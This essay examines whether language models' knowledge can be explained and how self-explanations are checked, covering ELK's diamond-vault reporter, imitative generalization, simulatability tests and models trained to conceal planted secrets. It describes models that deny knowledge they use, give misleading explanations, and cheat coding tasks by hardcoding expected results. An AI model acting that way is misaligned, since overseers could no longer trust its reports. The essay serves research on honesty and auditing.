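Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can tell leaves open why they can't tell it. An explanation might be possible but extremely long, or it might be impossible however long it was. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, defends the stronger claim with an argument about expert systems, which are programs that follow rules written by people:

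1. Suppose that rules people can read fully described everything a language model does.
2. A program that followed those rules would be an expert system.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. So no such rules exist, and whatever makes language models better than expert systems cannot be written as rules.

The third step is true of the expert systems that people have built, but it may not hold for every possible one. A language model is a program that follows exact arithmetic rules, and a person could read any one of those rules. The full set would describe everything the model does, but nobody could read or make sense of it all. The argument therefore supports the view that a complete explanation would be too long, rather than impossible.

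Cheng replies that the difficulty is structural. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese story who carves an ox with perfect skill. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on how hard he has pushed, which depends on the earlier angle. Cheng argues that if-then rules cannot capture quantities that all depend continuously on one another. But scientists routinely describe such quantities with equations. Cheng regards equations as approximations too, but an approximation can still explain a great deal. Cheng also grants that a thick enough manual could describe the butcher's skill in theory, though not in practice. This is close to the view that the explanation is only too long.

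Cheng also argues that a language model cannot fully explain itself, citing Gödel's theorem that certain formal systems contain true statements they cannot prove. Even if the theorem applied to language models, it would rule out only a complete explanation. A model could still truthfully explain much of what it had learned, and Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable.

Davies's idea of tacit knowledge helps clarify the dispute. Budding distinguishes two senses in which a rule can be tacit. In the epistemic sense, people can state the rule, but only after a lot of work to find it in the network. Budding's example is a network that has learned to make verbs agree with their subjects. In the metaphysical sense, a structure guides behavior, but no one could state what it represents, even in principle.

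Claude 3.5 Haiku's method of addition was also tacit only in the epistemic sense, since the researchers who traced it could explain it in a few sentences. It is much harder to show that something is tacit in the metaphysical sense, because a failed attempt to describe it may only mean that people don't yet have the right concepts, in which case a new word could make a description possible.

One way to test the two views is to see whether adding more written criteria eventually captures everything a model has learned. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on 2.8 million texts and records of how people had judged them, such as votes for jokes and decisions to accept scientific papers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the judgments from the texts. They also had language models propose many criteria, scored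 the texts on each, and trained another model to predict the judgments from those scores alone.

Written criteria accounted for at least 85% of what could be predicted in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. The gap tended to be larger in fields where more people took part in the judgments. It remained after the researchers accounted for the estimated gain from criteria they had not yet found, which they based on how often their searches turned up new ones.

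The model trained on the texts had learned something about good stories that the written criteria did not capture. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that this gap consists of tacit knowledge. Their estimate covers only criteria that similar searches would eventually find, and the models that scored the texts may have applied some criteria badly. Still, if someone asked the trained model why it ranked one story above another, its answer in words could easily leave out the same things.

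## Checking an explanation when nobody knows the right answer

When a model explains why it ranked one story above another, it may leave out part of what it learned, and nobody has a correct answer to check the explanation against. Training the model to explain itself better has the same problem, because a trainer can reward only the answers that people recognize as right. In 2021, three researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which works on making AI systems safe, used an imaginary vault to show how such training could go wrong.

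### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. Its predictor takes the footage so far from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people must judge by the video alone. They would approve a sequence that replaced the diamond with a good fake as readily as one that kept the diamond safe.

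The predictor must represent the swap somehow, or it could not predict the video so accurately. The natural solution is to add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Researchers would train the reporter on scenes that people can judge confidently, and hope that it also answered truthfully about the others.

However, two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. When people can see what happened, both reporters give the same answers and get the same reward. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and the training data contains no such scenes because nobody could label them. If people label some scenes wrongly,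 training even favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues see a similar risk in language models. As models become harder to understand, it may be unclear whether their words express what they have learned or predict what a person would say. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have been predicting what a person would say when it claimed to have carried the one. The reader that guessed people's countries from their names made a related mistake.

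### Remedies and replies

The researchers look for a solution by playing a game. One side proposes a way of training the reporter, and the other describes a situation in which a misleading reporter would still do as well as an honest one.

| Proposed remedy | How a misleading reporter could still succeed |
|---|---|
| Have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the result | It simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of |
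| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding first | It simulates the best-informed person, who still lacks some of what the predictor learned |
| Favor simple reporters | If the predictor's picture of the world is very large, translating it may be more complicated than simulating a person |
| Favor reporters that compute little | Working out what a person would believe may also be quick |
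| Favor reporters that use only early steps of the predictor's computation | If a thief disables the camera first, what people will believe is settled before the theft |
| Favor reporters that work with only one predictor | It checks for the expected predictor and gives nonsense answers with any other |
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | It uses that state like a dice roll, to pick one of the stories that fit the video |

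The reply about varying answers comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Of the other remedies, limiting computation seems the most promising. The direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, which could give it a lasting advantage if answering the training questions from the video alone were hard enough. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone could find such a set of questions.

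These replies show only that a remedy could fail. Nobody had trained a reporter for such a vault, and the researchers say it isn't obvious which kind training would produce. They require a remedy to work even in the worst case because a method that works on today's models might stop working, without much warning, on models that outsmart people. A remedy they reject could still be useful in practice.

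*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021) expressed hope for significant progress, or at least a clear understanding of the obstacle, by the end of 2022. The methods available for language models in 2026 still avoid the problem more than they solve it. Introspection adapters learn from behaviors that researchers planted, which is like having the operator of the vault in the 2021 report label the scenes. This training provides answers that an observer would not know, but only about the planted behaviors. Natural language autoencoders train mostly without human answers, but a description can be false and still allow reconstruction.

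### Searching for a text that people can use

Another approach is to give people the model's knowledge and let them answer the questions. Paul Christiano proposed a way to do this, called learning the prior or imitative generalization. Beth Barnes explains it with an example about dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

Suppose people have to label photos by breed but don't know the breeds. They have a collection of labeled photos, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, and a second, unlabeled collection in which some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the first collection might learn that a white lower half means a husky, and would then mislabel the huskies on grass. People would find that rule absurd. Imitative generalization uses their judgment by searching for a text z, here a guide to the breeds, with the highest score:

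score(z) = log P(z) + sum over labeled photos of log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how probable people consider the guide before they see any photos. P(y | x, z) is the probability they give to the correct label y for photo x, assuming the guide is true. The search needs far more of these judgments than people could make, so researchers would train models to imitate people's judgments. People would then use the winning guide to label some photos from the second collection, and another model would learn from those labels to label the rest.

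With invented numbers and logarithms to base 10, three guides might compare as follows:

| What the guide says about huskies | How probable people find it | Probability of the correct label | Score on 20 photos | Score on 200 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves | 1 in 1,000 | 0.90 | −3.9 | −12.2 |
| Photos with a white lower half | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.95 | −6.4 | −10.5 |
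| Some kind of dog | 1 in 10 | 0.50 | −7.0 | −61.2 |

For the guide about wolves, log P(z) is −3, and 20 photos add 20 × log 0.90, or about −0.9. The vague guide is easy to believe, but it loses because it doesn't help anyone label the photos. The guide about snow fits the photos slightly better than the one about wolves, perhaps because snow is easier to recognize, but people find it so improbable that it loses on 20 photos. By about 130 photos, its better fit makes up for that. Common sense therefore protects people from a bad rule only if the rule predicts no better than a good one, or if there isn't much data. A single counterexample can also help. If one of the 200 photos showed a husky on grass, and the snow guide gave the correct label a probability of only 0.01, the guide about wolves would score higher again.

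### What could go wrong with the text

Barnes calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm, partly because the text could be enormous. Everything a vision model knows about images would fill a very long guide, and some of it may be hard to put into words. People learn to recognize breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions, and it's even less clear how to write instructions for predicting a protein's shape. Searching over long texts is also difficult, because a computer can't improve a text by small numerical adjustments as it can a network's weights.

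AI assistants might find the relevant parts of a long text for people. Barnes also suggests making z a neural network with written notes on its parts, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People could then use the ear detector without knowing how it works. A false note, such as one that calls a snow detector a husky detector, might predict the labels just as well. But people could look at how the parts connect, and would doubt a husky detector that responded only to snow, not to ears, tail or fur.

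A text can also get the best score by being persuasive, because the score rewards what people find credible. A true explanation that sounds absurd therefore starts at a disadvantage, and the data may be too limited to make up for it. The data also cannot correct a false claim that makes no difference to the labels. For example, adding to a guide that huskies are descended from foxes would lower its score only to the extent that people doubted the claim.

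Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper problem, which they call ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of categories someone uses to describe the world. The account that best predicts the vault's video might not contain the category "diamond". People who adopted that account could predict what the camera would show, but might be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room. They would have to work out which parts of the account corresponded to a diamond, which is the reporter's original task.

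Even a perfect guide to dog breeds might not explain how a particular model identifies them. Imitative generalization finds a text that people can use to do the model's task, and people may prefer a different rule from the one the model uses. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow in the photos, a guide based on their resemblance to wolves is a better way to label dogs but a false explanation of the network.

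### Predicting the model's other answers

Researchers can check an existing model's explanation by testing predictions based on it. One such test, counterfactual simulatability, measures whether an explanation lets someone predict the model's answers to related questions. Nobody has to know the correct explanation, because researchers can compare the predictions with the model's actual answers.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and gave the explanation that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly was hard to find there too, but it answered the opposite. Although the explanation was factually sound, it was misleading about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

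To measure how often this happens, the researchers had language models write related questions and asked people what answer, if any, each explanation implied. They then calculated

precision = (predictions that match the model's answer) / (questions for which the explanation implies an answer)

An explanation could score well by covering only questions almost identical to the original, so the researchers also measured generality, which is higher when the questions covered differ more from one another. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it wrote its reasoning first and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards, compared with about 50% for guessing. When models had to argue for the answer they had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect at least some false explanations.

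People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01), although different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.39. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that rewarding convincing explanations in training would not produce informative ones, at least for these older models.

A high precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped, because someone might have predicted the answers without it. Later studies therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. In the notation of *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), an observer P sees a question x, the model's answer y and a new question x′, with or without the explanation e:

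gain = accuracy of P(x, y, e, x′) − accuracy of P(x, y, x′)

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this design with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. A weaker observer model gained about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger one about 15, probably because the stronger one could already predict more of the answers. Observers did not have to guess every time, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. Explanations written after the answer helped at least as much as chains of thought. The gain also depended on how the researchers changed the questions, and the most revealing kind of change differed between the two observer models, so a single figure for how much explanations help means little without details of the questions used.

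*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and treats such gains as a test of faithfulness. An explanation that supports predictions is useful, but it can describe the wrong process. A person who believed that Claude carried the one would correctly predict its answer to 47 plus 38 and to most other sums, because the school method and the model's own method give the same results. An explanation can also improve predictions just by supplying facts about the world. If a model usually answers correctly, an observer who learns the relevant facts will predict its answers better, whether or not the model used those facts.

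### Changing the stated cause

Researchers can test whether an explanation names a real cause by changing that cause and seeing whether the answer changes. The swap from Texas to California is therefore better evidence than any number of correct predictions about capitals. An explanation can predict answers correctly and still fail this test. Claude's account of carrying the one fails it because the calculation contained no such step for researchers to change.

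Changing the text the model reads is easier. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models propose an edit that would change their answer, then checks whether it does. It also measures whether the edit involves the words people consider relevant and how small the edit is, since rewriting the whole input might change the answer without showing which part mattered.

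Even a small edit that changes a model's decision can support a false explanation. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's age but gives low income as the reason. Researchers double the income and the model approves the loan, because a high enough income outweighs the age. This shows that income can affect the decision, but not that it was the reason for this rejection. To detect the effect of age, the researchers would also have to change the age and leave the income alone, but nothing in the explanation would suggest that test. In the hint experiments, researchers knew what to change because they had added the hint themselves.

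*From Plausible to Actionable* argues that existing tests of this kind don't suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because the same model can give different answers and explanations to a repeated question. If a model approves an unchanged application three times in ten, one approval after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. Running both versions many times and comparing the approval rates would deal with this, but not with the problem of the unmentioned age.

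### Teaching a person or another model

A stricter test of an explanation is to teach it to someone and see whether they can then do what the model does. The grandmasters solved more puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves, though they were given no explanation in words. The plug-in test for new words is similar, except that the learner is a model.

Such a test can show that a lesson contains something useful. For a person who wants to play better chess, that matters more than whether the lesson is faithful to the model. But the learner may succeed by using a different rule from the model's. Someone who learned to spot huskies by the snow would label the whole first collection correctly, even if the model that taught them had used the shape of the ears. Testing the learner on huskies on grass would reveal the difference, but researchers have to realize that grass matters. When the learner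 is another model, the lesson may also work for reasons no person could follow, as the word "lack" did when it made two models give shorter answers.

### Models with planted secrets

The remaining option is to try a method first on models for which researchers do know the answer. AuditBench is one such test. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by training models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they have it, so the test does not assume that the model is cooperating.

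Researchers gave models three kinds of secret. Some models gave hints about a word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed coded instructions in its prompt, such as an instruction to reply in Polish, without revealing what they meant. The rest gave advice suited to a user of one sex, but denied knowing the user's sex when asked. Each model used its secret about as well as an ordinary model that had the information in its prompt, so it clearly had the knowledge.

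A smaller model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for and gave it the output of one technique at a time. The most effective techniques needed no access to the model's activations. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, "My secret is:", and let it finish the sentence. In another, they had the model write the user's side of the conversation, because they thought it had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. With these methods, the auditor guessed the coded instructions and the user's sex correctly more than 90% of the time, although random guessing would be right about sex half the time. The methods worked much less well for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it, but asking for the word in another language helped.

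Reading the activations with the logit lens or sparse autoencoder features also helped the auditor, but less. One reason is that a model can refuse a direct question without representing its secret in the activations, so there may be nothing to find. Asking a model about a rule has the same problem when the question doesn't trigger the rule.

Success on planted secrets may not carry over to knowledge that a model acquired differently. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers trained two kinds of model almost entirely on conversations about the secret. This left unusual patterns in the activations, which made it unrealistically easy for methods that read activations to find the secret word. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A method that relied on such patterns could pass every test on planted secrets and still give false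 explanations of an ordinary model. Completing "My secret is:" has a different weakness, which is that a model with no secret will also finish the sentence, and its answer will look like a real secret.

OpenAI has tried to train models to confess honestly. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. The reward for this report depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so hiding a fault earns no extra reward. In OpenAI's tests, models that had broken an instruction usually admitted it.

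Separating the two rewards removes a reason to lie, but a judge still has to decide whether a confession is honest. When a model cheats on a programming task by writing the expected results into its code, the judge can find them there. But if the model subtly favors one side in a summary of a long dispute, the judge may see nothing wrong and would then reward a denial, just as it would reward a false report that the diamond was safe.
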